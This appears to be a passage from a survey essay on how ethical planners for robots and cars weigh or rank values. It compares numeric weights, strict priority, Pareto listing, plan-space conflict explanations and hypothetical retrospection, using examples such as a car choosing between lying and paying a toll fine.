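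Planners can work directly with user preferences that leave some outcomes incomparable. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022) does this when the results of actions are uncertain. For each outcome, the method forms the set of all outcomes that are at least as good, then compares policies by their probability of ending in each set. It can therefore rank some policies without assigning numbers to outcomes.

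### A small gain above a large loss

The usual objection to strict priority is that the smallest gain in a higher value outweighs any loss in the lower ones. If the blood robot's goals are ranked last, it waits out of politeness even when a patient is bleeding to death, unless someone has lowered its degree of morality.

Uncertainty makes the problems with strict priority worse, because many actions slightly change the probability of some serious harm. Kolker and colleagues tested strict priority on the problem of Hal, who could steal insulin from his neighbour Carla. When Carla's life had priority, no risk to her was permissible, so Hal had to stay at home, even though in the model he had a 60 per cent chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin. When Hal's life had priority, any chance of saving him justified putting Carla at risk.

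One argument for strict priority between values is that, when values are simply added up, enough minor benefits can outweigh a major one. Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot (2023), in *Différentiation des modalités du Bien*, imagine a doctor who can either save one patient's life, worth 10, or give chocolate to eleven patients, worth 1 each. Adding up the values favours the chocolate by 11 to 10. If the life were worth 1,000 instead, chocolate for 1,001 patients would still outweigh it.

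Gervois and colleagues let the modeller declare some values superior to others and leave the remaining pairs unranked. One action is better than another if at least one value favours it, and every value that favours the other action is inferior to some value that favours this one. Once the doctor's values rank life above chocolate, no amount of chocolate can compensate for the death. If no value is declared superior to another, the rule reduces to choosing undominated actions. Gervois and colleagues prove that the resulting preferences never contradict each other or form a cycle, but they call the absoluteness of superiority a strong assumption. If one action scored 10.01 for human life and another scored 10, the first would win however badly it scored on values inferior to human life.

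This case cannot arise in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, because a plan either satisfies a value or violates it. As a result, one short beep violates "never annoy anyone" as much as an hour of honking does. Grandi and colleagues list the handling of values that people satisfy by degrees as a weakness of their approach.

Giving values the same rank avoids some extreme results. When Kolker and colleagues ranked Hal's and Carla's lives equally, their method chose the theft because Hal was in greater danger. But the planner then needs another way to decide between values of equal rank, such as comparing possible regrets, as Kolker and colleagues do, or voting, as Hayashi and colleagues do.

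Changing the order of values in emergencies, as the degree of morality does, lets the robot save the bleeding patient, but it can also make the robot too disruptive. Once punctuality ranks above avoiding annoyance, the robot would wake a whole ward to prevent the slightest delay.

A modeller can soften both extremes by splitting a value into several levels. "Never sound the horn for more than two seconds" could rank above the delivery, and "never sound it at all" below it. The robot would then give a short blast if the delivery would otherwise be late, but never a longer one, however urgent the delivery. Someone still has to choose the two-second limit. Hospital staff can discuss it without first deciding how many minutes of delay a patient's sleep is worth, but the robot would let the blood arrive late rather than sound the horn for 2.1 seconds, because that would violate the higher value.

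## What numeric weights assume about values

Ordinary weights are added together, so a modeller who writes "honesty: 2" assumes that enough of another value can make up for any loss of honesty. A strict priority order does not allow this, because no amount of a lower value can make up for the loss of a higher one. The modeller who uses weights also makes several other assumptions that are harder to notice.

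### Substitution

In the hospital dilemma of Jedwabny and colleagues, let h be the benefit of the highway (originally 5), f the fine (6) and p the penalty for lying (2). Arriving earns 10 points, so the side road scores 10, the honest highway plan 10 + h − f, and the lying plan 10 + h − p. The lying plan is best exactly when p is smaller than both h and f.

With the original values, lying scores lower than taking the side road once its penalty exceeds 5. Suppose a modeller therefore sets the penalty to 6, but the next trip has four passengers and the highway is worth 5 for each of them. The side road still scores 10, but lying now scores 24. Paying the fine also scores 24, so the two options tie, and if the fine were raised too, the car would lie.

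| Benefit of the highway | Fine | Lying is the best plan if its penalty is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (one passenger) | 6 | 5 |
| 20 (four passengers) | 6 | 6 |
| 20 (four passengers) | 15 | 15 |
| 40 (eight passengers) | 30 | 30 |

The car tells the same lie in every row, and many people would say that the lie is no more acceptable when the car is full. In the extreme version of this view, honesty has strict priority over speed. James Griffin calls this relation "trumping", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry.

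Joseph Raz objects to substitution for a different reason. Most people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have such a relationship at all. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more, since it would then be irrational ever to choose the money. Ruth Chang replies that this makes the limits of comparison depend on which social conventions a person has joined. Still, a patient might feel similar indignation on learning that a hospital's robot would reveal a diagnosis if doing so earned enough points.

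A defender of weights can answer that a sum does not have to grow without limit. The modeller could give a weight of 5 to the goal that at least one passenger benefits from the highway, 2.5 to the goal that at least two do, and keep halving the weight for each additional passenger, so that the total never reaches 10. With a penalty of 10 for lying, the car would never lie while the side road is open, however many passengers it carries. But the tenth passenger's time would count for only about 0.01 points, and that passenger could reasonably resent this.

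### Independence

A sum also assumes that the worth of one goal does not depend on which other goals the plan achieves. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several good and bad features, call the precise condition *mutual preferential independence*. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) explains the condition and traces it to a 1976 textbook by Keeney and Raiffa. For any group of features, if two options differ only in that group, a person's preference between them must not depend on what the features they share are.

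If this condition fails, no sum of separate scores can reproduce the person's preferences. If it holds for three or more features, such a sum exists under some technical assumptions. Those assumptions fit quantities such as price better than goals that are either true or false, so for soft goals the condition is necessary but may not be enough.

Suppose a robot can knock on a patient's door, announce itself and refill the water jug, but has time for only two of these. Knocking and announcing each have a weight of 3 because they warn the patient, and refilling the jug has a weight of 2. The planner chooses knocking and announcing, for a total of 6. But a patient who has heard the knock gains nothing from the announcement, so the total counts the warning twice. The chosen plan is worth only 3, while knocking and refilling the jug would have been worth 5. The condition fails because announcing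 is better than refilling the jug if the robot has not knocked, and worse if it has.

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives a similar example of a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but hardly cares about the second if the first is there. Morton suggests finding the more basic value behind both, which is having somewhere to exercise. For the robot, a single soft goal, "the patient has had a warning", with a weight of 3, would replace the two overlapping ones.

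Sometimes there is no more basic value, and the modeller has to weight combinations of goals. Do, Benton and colleagues pointed out in *Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies* that earlier work on partial satisfaction planning assumed goals were independent. In *Handling Goal Utility Dependencies in a Satisfiability Framework*, Russell and Holden (2010) give examples where a combination adds value and where it reduces it. A photograph and a rock sample from the same site are worth more together than separately because they give better scientific coverage. A second set of chairs can be worth less than nothing because it gets in the way.

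In the worst case, the modeller needs a number for every possible set of goals, which is more than a million numbers for 20 goals. Both papers therefore divide the goals into small groups G₁, …, Gₖ, which may overlap, and add up a score for each group:

u(S) = Σ fᵢ(S ∩ Gᵢ),

where S is the set of goals the plan achieves and fᵢ gives the worth of each combination within group i. If the 20 goals form ten separate pairs, 40 numbers are enough.

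Russell and Holden penalize each combination in a group by how far its value falls short of the group's highest. For knocking and announcing, the highest value is 3, so the penalty is 3 if the robot does neither and 0 otherwise. A general-purpose solver then searches for the plan with the smallest total of penalties and action costs, within a fixed number of time steps. On some sets of problems, this method solved two to three times as many subproblems as an earlier integer programming method. On others it solved fewer, but by a smaller margin.

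The repair works only for interactions the modeller has noticed. Twenty goals have 190 pairs to check, and interactions between moral goals are easy to overlook. Suppose lying has a penalty of 2 and apologising for a lie has a weight of 3. A robot that lies and apologises scores one point more than one that tells the truth, so it lies in order to apologise. The modeller should have made the 3 points a penalty for lying without apologising.

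### Complete comparison

For any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. A score can therefore represent a person's preferences only if, for every pair of options, the person prefers one or finds the two equally good. The preferences also can't form a cycle, as in Morton's example of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate, and hot chocolate to tea.

The best-known challenge to complete ranking is the *small-improvement argument*. Suppose a care robot can either keep a patient's secret or tell the patient's worried daughter the truth, and a thoughtful person judges that neither plan is better. If the two plans were exactly equal, any slight improvement to the first, such as getting the robot back to its charger a minute sooner, would make it better than telling the daughter. Most people would say that saving a minute does not make keeping the secret the better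 plan. It seems to follow that the original plans were not equal and that neither was better, which no pair of numeric scores can express.

Raz argues from the example of a choice between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. He concludes that the careers are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In his view, a person facing such a choice has enough reason to choose either.

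Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that one thing may be neither better than, worse than nor equally good as another, but argues that the two can still be comparable through a fourth relation, "on a par". For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, yet they don't seem equally creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, with each slightly less creative than the one before, until one is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to that final sculptor, and one small step should not make a comparable pair incomparable, so Chang concludes that Mozart is comparable to Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as one can argue by small steps that a few grains of sand are a heap.

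Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that vagueness explains the original cases as well. "Better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it may be indeterminate which of two careers is better even though it isn't false that one of them is. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl go further and argue that all comparative expressions in natural language obey a rule of comparability, so of any two good things, one is at least as good as the other. If so, at least one judgment in the small-improvement argument is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which. In *In defense of value incomparability*, Risberg and Carlsson (2024) answer the part of their case that relies on the principle that a good thing is always better than one that is not good.

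If the problem is vagueness, a range of weights may be equally acceptable, and a planner could treat one plan as better only if it ranks higher under every weight in the range. If Dorr and colleagues are right, a correct ranking exists, but the modeller's weights may not match it. A modeller could also represent each value by an interval instead of a single number, but Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals cannot model parity.

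*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) shows that machines can also work with incomplete rankings. It rejects a purely numerical order when a decision involves things as different as human lives and strategic goods. Its utilitarian test accepts a decision only if both its good and bad effects are preferable to those of the alternatives. If one decision has the better benefits and the other has the lesser harms, the verdict is "undetermined". That is a sensible answer for a human operator, but a robot working alone still has to choose what to do.

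Such a robot could follow Amartya Sen's rule of choosing any option that is not worse than another, but repeated choices can then cause a problem. Suppose plans A and B are incommensurable, and so are A and a slightly worse version of B. The robot may switch from A to the worse B, and later from the worse B to a slightly worse version of A. The rule permits each switch, but the robot ends up with a worse plan than it started with. A fixed score prevents this, because a planner that maximises the score never moves to a plan with a lower one. Broome's answer for people is that someone who chooses A over B has also chosen A over everything worse than B. A robot could follow the same advice by remembering which plans it has already rejected.

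### Order and amount

When users of Principles2Plan grade ethical features from 1 to 5, they clearly express an order. Numbers that express only an order form an *ordinal scale*, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. On an *interval scale*, the differences between the numbers also have meaning. Smith and Dyer's example is a doctor who rates San Francisco at 100, Boston at 60, Chicago at 15 and Ann Arbor at 0. If these ratings form an interval scale, moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago.

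A planner that adds grades treats them as amounts. Suppose a user grades lying 4, breaching privacy 3 and disturbing a patient 2. One plan includes a lie, and the other includes a breach of privacy and a disturbance.

| Numbers for the five grades | Plan with the lie | Plan with the breach and the disturbance | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | the lie |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 8 | 4 + 2 = 6 | the breach and the disturbance |
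| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | tie |

All three rows express the same order. The last row subtracts 1 from every grade in the first, which preserves the differences between grades but favours the plan with more violations. The grades therefore also need a meaningful zero, which stands for a violation that does not matter at all. A user might easily give that meaning to 1, the lowest grade on the form.

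Some economists and decision theorists doubt that strength of preference means anything. An observer can see which of two drinks a person chooses, but not how strongly the person prefers it. Smith and Dyer report that Mark Machina, if asked to compare the strength of two preferences, would have asked what the question meant. Dyer replies that people are willing to compare improvements, which suggests that the idea makes sense to them.

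If a moral theory only ranks options, the modeller can avoid numeric weights. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, consider weighted constraints the natural choice for utilitarianism but recommend CP-nets (diagrams of conditional preferences) for theories that are hard to quantify. They warn that working out which of two options ranks higher in a CP-net can take a great deal of computation, which may be unacceptable in an emergency.

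### Asking people for weights

Morton considers it meaningless to ask how important one criterion is compared with another. "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" has no answer until somebody says how much money and how many lives. People can answer a question with specific amounts, such as how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a certain number of lives on average.

*Swing weighting* includes such amounts in the question. Morton asks a house buyer to imagine owning a house that is the worst available in every respect: it costs £220,000, is far from the centre, has no character and measures 500 square feet. The buyer says which feature they would raise to the best available level first, second, third and fourth, and then how valuable each improvement is as a fraction of the first. In the example, cutting the price to £120,000 gets a weight of 1, moving to the centre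 0.85, growing to 700 square feet 0.5 and gaining character 0.3. These weights apply only to those particular improvements. If prices had ranged only from £120,000 to £125,000, the weight of price should have been much lower, even though the buyer cares about money as much as before.

*Tradeoff weighting* replaces the fractions with a choice. The analyst offers a small house for £120,000 and a large one for £220,000, and raises the price of the small one until the buyer likes both equally. Suppose this happens at £180,000. The buyer has already said that a rise from £120,000 to £180,000 loses half the value of the whole price range, so the rise from £180,000 to £220,000 loses the other half. The extra space makes up for that second rise, so it has half the weight of price.

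A modeller could use the same method for the toll gate by asking how much longer the side road must take before the passenger would rather lie, and how much longer before they would rather pay the fine. If the answers are 15 minutes for the lie and 45 for the fine, the fine should be as bad as three such lies, and the modeller can ask whether that seems right. Morton recommends such consistency checks because mathematically equivalent questions can feel different to the person answering them.

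A weighted sum can misrank outcomes even when it is built from a person's careful answers. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, from 0 to 1, by the square root of its length in years. With income held constant, nine years at a quality of 0.6 are worth 1.8, and 50 years at a quality of 0.2 are worth about 1.41. An analyst asks which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, and the person says 0.6. Similar questions about length give a second scale. If the analyst rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and adds them with equal weights, the nine good years score 0.92 and the 50 bad years score 1, which reverses the person's ranking.

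The person's preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence, and a correct sum exists, but it uses logarithms and puts the halfway point at about 0.45. The mistake was to assume *difference independence*, which requires an improvement in one feature to be worth the same whatever the other features are. Here, better health is worth more in a longer life. Smith and Dyer say that analysts routinely make this assumption without mentioning it, and recommend checking it separately.

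### Plans that no weights select

Suppose a robot can spend the afternoon helping one patient, helping another, or going back and forth between them, which wastes time in the corridor. The benefits to the two patients are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), respectively. All three plans are undominated, meaning no other plan is better for one patient without being worse for the other.

Let the first patient's benefit have weight w and the second's have weight 1 − w. The balanced plan gives each patient 4, so it scores 4 for every w. The other two plans score 10w and 10(1 − w). These scores add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5, and no choice of w makes the balanced plan score highest. If the balanced plan gave each patient 6 instead, it would score highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

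*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, states that the best-scoring option is always undominated if all the weights are positive. The reverse, that every undominated option scores best under some set of weights, holds only under a convexity condition. For any two options, some available option must be at least as good as their average in every respect. The example fails this condition because the balanced plan falls short of (5, 5), the average of the two one-sided plans. Planning problems often fail it because plans are separate points with nothing in between. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes the same limitation in training language models for several objectives at once.

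A different formula, the weighted Tchebycheff score, can select the balanced plan. The score is a plan's largest weighted shortfall on any value from an ideal, here (10, 10), and the planner chooses the plan with the lowest score. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 10 for each one-sided plan and 6 for the balanced one. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses this score to improve the software that surrounds a language model, but notes that its advantage matters only when the objectives conflict. In one of the paper's tests, a single design eventually scored best on both objectives.

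Loreggia and colleagues discuss another alternative, which judges a plan by its worst component. The balanced plan then scores 4 and the others 0. But this rule scores (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally, so the robot might withhold help that would leave nobody worse off.

A utilitarian could say that nothing needs fixing, since 10 units of help are more than 8. Someone who still prefers the balanced plan presumably cares about fairness as well as help, and can add a soft goal that both patients receive some. When w is 0.5, the one-sided plans score 5 and the balanced plan scores 4, so any weight above 1 for fairness is enough. The balanced plan could not win before only because the score left out fairness. But a modeller has to know that fairness matters in order to add this goal, and would never find the balanced plan by varying the original weights.

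### Consistency tests from social choice

Social choice theory studies how to turn preferences into decisions, for instance through voting, and has developed tests of whether a method of choosing is consistent. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (2024), Limarga, Song and colleagues applied seven of these tests, and eight properties drawn from moral philosophy, to ethical principles for plans.

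They compared five principles. Utilitarianism permits only the plans with the highest total goodness, while "hedonism", as they define it, permits any plan that leaves the world better than it was. "No new harm" forbids causing an avoidable harm, "remove harm" forbids leaving an existing harm that another plan would remove, and "harm avoidance" combines the two.

Utilitarianism was the only principle to pass all seven tests from social choice. One of these, consistency preservation, requires a principle to permit at least one plan whenever any plan is available. Utilitarianism does because it maximises utility, but the other four principles may forbid every plan.

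Limarga and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a burning office. Evacuating the employees first leads to avoidable damage to the building, while putting out the fire first leads to avoidable injuries. If both count as harms, harm avoidance permits no plan. Utilitarianism permits some plans, but somebody has to decide how much damage is as bad as an injury. With one set of values, utilitarianism allowed the robot to put out the fire before evacuating anyone. They acknowledge that the comparison is not straightforward, and also try ranking safety above the building, which leaves only plans that start with the evacuation.

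The principles based on harm also fail the Aizerman test, under which removing forbidden plans from the list must not make another forbidden plan permissible. Suppose the exits jam and the robot can no longer evacuate anyone. Every remaining plan involves injuries, so the injuries no longer count as avoidable, and harm avoidance now permits putting out the fire. This seems reasonable, since a robot should not be blamed for failing to do the impossible. These principles do pass another of the seven tests, named after Kenneth Arrow, which requires that if at least one permissible plan remains after others are removed, the permissible plans are exactly the remaining ones that were permissible before. They can therefore fail the Aizerman test only when no plan was permissible to begin with.

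A planner that maximises a fixed score passes all seven tests whatever the weights are, even if the score rewards the car for lying. The tests are therefore good evidence that weights lead to orderly choices, but they are no evidence that a particular set of weights is right. Limarga and colleagues doubt that consistency preservation is as compelling in ethics as in voting, because sometimes every available plan is wrong.

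### The case for weights

Weights still have practical advantages despite these objections. Morton describes the method as transparent and easy to understand because it involves only elementary arithmetic. If a hospital assigns a weight of 8 to medicine and 3 to courtesy, staff and patients can read that judgment and dispute it. If the hospital left the judgment to a programmer's habits or the planner's search order, the robot would still favour one value over the other, but nobody could look up by how much.

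The robot also has to carry out one plan. Philosophers can leave honesty and privacy unranked, but a car at a toll gate will either present its own identity or not. The need to choose does not by itself justify numeric weights, because a planner can choose one plan without ranking all the others or specifying how much better it is. But a modeller who refuses to set weights needs some other rule for choosing.

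Weights are also easy to test. Morton recommends varying them after every analysis to see whether the result changes, and thinks the method is meant to help people explore a decision, because conflicting objectives have no single right answer. In the house example, the winner costs £180,000, is moderately close to the centre and scores 173. The most central house scores 148.5 and would overtake the winner only if the weight of closeness rose from 0.85 to more than about 1.67, so a buyer who is unsure whether the weight should be 0.8 or 1 doesn't need to decide.

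The same check shows which moral disagreements change what the car does. With one passenger and the original fine, one person may set the penalty for lying at 1 and another at 4, but the car lies in both cases. They only need to agree on whether the lie is worse than losing the benefit of the highway, which is easier than agreeing on how bad lying is on a scale from 1 to 5.

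## Showing the trade-offs before choosing

A modeller can test weights only after choosing some. Another approach is to show people what the planner can achieve and let them pick a plan before anyone sets any weights. This can help because people may not know their priorities until they see what each one rules out. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, mention a property that seems important until the user sees that it excludes many others and reconsiders it.

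### Listing the best combinations

If a planner is not given the user's preferences among combinations of goals, it can list all the undominated plans and let the user choose. With soft goals, one plan dominates another if it achieves all the same goals and at least one more.

In the hospital dilemma, each of the three plans achieves a different pair of the soft goals (the highway, no fine and no lie), so all three are undominated. A plan in which the car presented a false identity and was still fined would achieve only the highway goal, so both of the other highway plans would dominate it.

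The direct way to find the best combinations is to run a planner many times. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) start with all the soft goals and run the planner to check whether they can be achieved together. If they can't, the method removes one goal at a time and tries again, until every remaining set has a plan. In the hospital dilemma this takes four runs, one for the full set and one for each pair. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of goals.

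Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues replaced the separate runs with a single search in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*. The search explores the states within the budget and keeps a list of the largest goal sets found so far. It abandons a state when a heuristic proves that no new combination of goals can be reached from it. They tested the method on 1,517 problems with a budget of 75 per cent of the lowest known cost of achieving all the goals. The new search completed the list for 745 problems, compared with 522 for the best earlier version. Computing the full list was no harder on these problems than finding a single best plan, since the planner by Katz and colleagues, which only had to find one plan with as many goals as possible, solved 705.

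The same method works for rules about what happens during a plan, such as keeping a fire exit clear throughout. It covers all but one kind of preference that PDDL3 can express.

The planner has to keep track of more when values are measured in amounts. If a robot can reach the same corridor after telling one lie and waking nobody, or after telling no lies and waking two patients, the planner has to keep both routes, because neither is better on both counts. The final list includes compromises that no set of weights would have selected, such as the afternoon split between two patients.

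The main difficulty is that the list can be too long for a person to read, however fast the planner is. If a robot has 20 errands of one minute each and a limit of ten minutes, any ten errands form a best combination, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them.

### Why not this goal too?

People can explore a long list by asking about one plan at a time. Eifler, Jörg Hoffmann and their colleagues developed a method for answering the question "Why does the plan not achieve this goal?" by listing the goals the user would have to give up to achieve it.

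The system derives its answers from conflicts. A conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. The hospital dilemma has one conflict, which contains all three soft goals. If the planner proposes the highway with the false identity and the passenger asks why the car doesn't tell the truth, the system removes honesty from the conflict and reports that telling the truth would mean giving up either the highway or the clean record.

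If roadworks close the side road, every plan uses the highway. The only remaining conflict is between honesty and avoiding a fine, so the answer simplifies to "the car would have to pay the fine."

Earlier methods displayed one alternative plan in answer to such questions, much as Principles2Plan shows the plans with and without ethical rules side by side. Eifler and colleagues object that two plans may also differ in ways unrelated to the question. A passenger who saw only the honest highway plan might conclude that honesty always leads to a fine and overlook the side road. A conflict holds for every plan in the model, so it doesn't depend on which alternative the planner finds.

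The user works in rounds, each time selecting some soft goals that the next plan must achieve, inspecting the plan and asking questions about it. The planner ignores the unselected goals, so its plan may have the car lie unnecessarily. If the user then asks about honesty, the system replies that the plan could include it and still achieve all the selected goals. If no plan achieves all the selected goals, the system lists the conflicts among them.

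In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) added the question of how to achieve a missing goal. They answer it with corrections, which are minimal sets of goals whose removal makes all the others achievable together. A correction must contain at least one goal from every conflict. After the roadworks, for example, the passenger can drop either honesty or the clean record.

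These answers show which other goals must be given up to achieve a goal, without measuring the goals in a common unit. They don't show how large the fine is, because each property is either true or false. A modeller can add properties with thresholds, such as "the fine is at most 20 euros", but each added property can create new conflicts.

### Tests with users

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* reports the main test of the method, a study that Eifler, Brandao and colleagues ran with paid online participants. Each of three tasks had 100 participants, half of whom could ask questions about the plans. In one task, a parent had to fit shopping, sports and music lessons into an afternoon. The others involved delivering parcels with limited fuel and collecting data with a Mars rover.

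Participants had no personal stake in these tasks, so the researchers gave every property a fixed number of points. Participants received £5 for taking part and up to £2.50 more for a high total. Neither the planner nor the explanation system used the points.

| Task | Optional properties | Conflicts | Average score with explanations, after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | higher (p = 0.01) |
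| Parcel transport | 15 | 37 | higher (p = 0.01) |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | no clear difference (p = 0.88) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. In the rover task, people who had used the system in an earlier task gained more from the explanations than the full group did, but this advantage was not statistically significant either. Participants rated the helpfulness of the explanations at about 6 out of 7 in all three tasks.

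The way participants were excluded may have exaggerated the benefit. Eifler and colleagues removed people from the explanation group if they asked no questions, because they had not used the explanations. They had no similar way to remove less engaged people from the other group, so the participants left in the explanation group may have been more motivated than those in the other group.

The points also changed what the study measured. The method is meant for people who cannot express their preferences as numbers. In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, which describes a pilot with six planning researchers, Eifler and Hoffmann conceded that assigning points contradicts this assumption. With points assigned, an ordinary over-subscription planner could have found the best total by itself. The study therefore shows that explanations can help people find good combinations of goals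 when they know what they want, but it does not test whether they help people decide how much honesty matters to them.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave 131 people a larger version of the parent's afternoon, with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Each correction leaves one best combination, so a complete list of these combinations would have had 313 entries. One group chose questions from a menu, and the other could type them to a language model that translated between everyday language and the explanation system. After 15 minutes, the average score was 20.8 out of 27 with the language model and 20.5 with the menu. The difference was not significant, but people found the language model more helpful. Only 19 of the 131 reached the maximum score, so people who know their weights would do better to give them to a planner.

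Seeing the trade-offs can also change people's values in ways that some would object to. A parent who learns that grandma's shopping blocks four other errands may sensibly postpone it. But if a hospital learns that patient privacy blocks four other goals, it may start to treat privacy as something it can trade away. The system presents both conflicts in the same form, so a modeller who regards privacy as non-negotiable should make it a hard goal before anyone starts asking the system questions.

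### Naming the principle behind a verdict

A conflict shows what an honest plan cannot achieve, but not whether a dishonest plan is morally acceptable. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues describe a system that checks whether a plan is acceptable under an ethical principle and explains the result. It uses simple versions of deontology, utilitarianism and do-no-harm, three of the six formal principles.

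Suppose a do-no-harm planner recommends leaving the lever alone in the switch version of the trolley problem, and the user asks why it didn't recommend pulling the lever. The system creates a new planning problem in which the plan must include pulling the lever and satisfy the do-no-harm principle. This problem has no solution, so the system drops the principle, finds a plan that pulls the lever, and compares the two plans. It explains that pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes one person's death, while doing nothing is permissible because it does not cause the other five deaths. The user can then repeat the question under utilitarianism and learn that pulling the lever is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one.

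To enforce do-no-harm, the system adds a fact for each possible harm that records whether one of the agent's actions caused it. The plan may not end with any harm recorded as caused by the agent. This is much easier to check than the full definition, but it makes a robot at fault for spoiling medicine that the staff would have spoiled anyway, and the explanation reflects that judgment.

Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people understand a robot's moral reasoning. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of the 245 who took 3 to 30 minutes. Each participant read the robot's verdict on pulling the lever, with a reason based on one of the three principles. About half also read its verdict on doing nothing. Participants then predicted the same robot's verdict on pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

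Those who had read the utilitarian reason were more likely to expect the robot to approve of pushing than those who had read either of the other reasons. The verdicts alone can't explain this, because both the utilitarian and the deontological robot had permitted pulling the lever. Participants must have applied the reasons to the new case. Adding the verdict on doing nothing had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because participants could work it out.

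The study covered one pair of dilemmas, and each principle fit into a sentence. A rule with several conditions, such as double effect, would probably need a longer explanation. Being able to predict a robot's verdicts doesn't mean agreeing with them, but it puts a hospital in a better position to reject the principle behind them.

### Looking back from every outcome

In Kolker and colleagues' work on Hal's lost insulin, the program also makes the choice. It first computes the undominated courses of action, then compares them under several moral theories. The outcomes are uncertain, which classical planning does not allow, so each course of action is a policy rather than a fixed plan.

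The comparison uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure proposed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The agent imagines looking back on its decision from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was right, given what it knew at the time. In an example from Kolker and colleagues, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. The company would have nothing to regret if the research failed, because it took a reasonable risk, but if it made the beauty product it would have missed a chance to save lives.

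An outcome of a policy is regrettable under a theory if another policy could have led to an outcome that the theory ranks higher, and if the theory already ranked that other policy higher when the agent had to decide. For each policy, the program adds up the probabilities of regrettable outcomes under all the theories. It then chooses the policy with the lowest total.

In the simple version of Hal's problem, one theory counts each death as −10 and the other forbids stealing. Expected welfare is −5 if Hal steals the insulin and −8.4 if he waits two hours.

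| Policy | Regret about welfare | Regret about stealing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Waiting is regrettable on welfare grounds if Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84. Stealing is never regrettable on those grounds, even if both people die, because it offered the better prospects, but it always breaks the rule against stealing. If the theories have equal rank, Hal should wait.

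A weighted score would need a penalty for theft in the same units as deaths. Hal would steal if that penalty were below 3.4 and wait if it were above. Retrospection doesn't need a common unit, because each theory compares outcomes only on its own scale. If each death counted as −1,000 instead of −10, the table would stay the same, but under a weighted score with a fixed theft penalty of 5, Hal would switch from waiting to stealing. Kolker and colleagues also contrast their method with that of Ecoffet and Lehman, who give each theory a number for its credibility and a budget of votes. Retrospection instead lets people rank one theory above another or leave them equal.

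The choice of theories can still affect the decision, much as weights would. Suppose we add a third theory that counts only Hal's welfare. It also favours stealing, so it raises the regret of waiting by 0.84 to 1.68, while the regret of stealing stays at 1. Hal should now steal, although the first theory already included his welfare. The method also doesn't account for how much is at stake, so a regret about a death and a regret about a small theft count equally if they are equally probable and the theories have the same rank.

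In a classical planning problem, every plan has a single certain outcome. Each regret would then be 0 or 1, and the total would be the number of theories that prefer some other plan. The procedure would lose its main advantage, distinguishing a bad decision from a good one with bad luck.

The longer version of Hal's problem had 286 combinations of situation and time. With no limit on costs, the program found eight undominated policies and chose among them in less than a tenth of a second. Larger problems can have far more undominated policies, and the program has to compare the outcomes of all of them.

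### When nobody is there to choose

The conflict explanations need a person to respond in every round. In the user studies, people spent up to half an hour on one problem, and the researchers had computed the conflicts in advance because computing them takes a long time. A car at a toll gate doesn't have that much time, and if its passenger is unconscious, it has no one to ask. It could wait at the barrier until somebody replies, but that would also be a choice, since it accepts a delay to avoid both the lie and the fine.

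Suppose the owner looks at all three plans the evening before and picks the side road, giving up the faster journey to avoid both the lie and the fine. In the morning, roadworks close the side road. The car must now either lie or be fined, and the owner's choice doesn't show which is worse, because the side road avoided both. A ranking of the three values or a set of weights would decide between them. The owner could also have asked the system what would happen if the side road were closed, but only if they had thought of that possibility.
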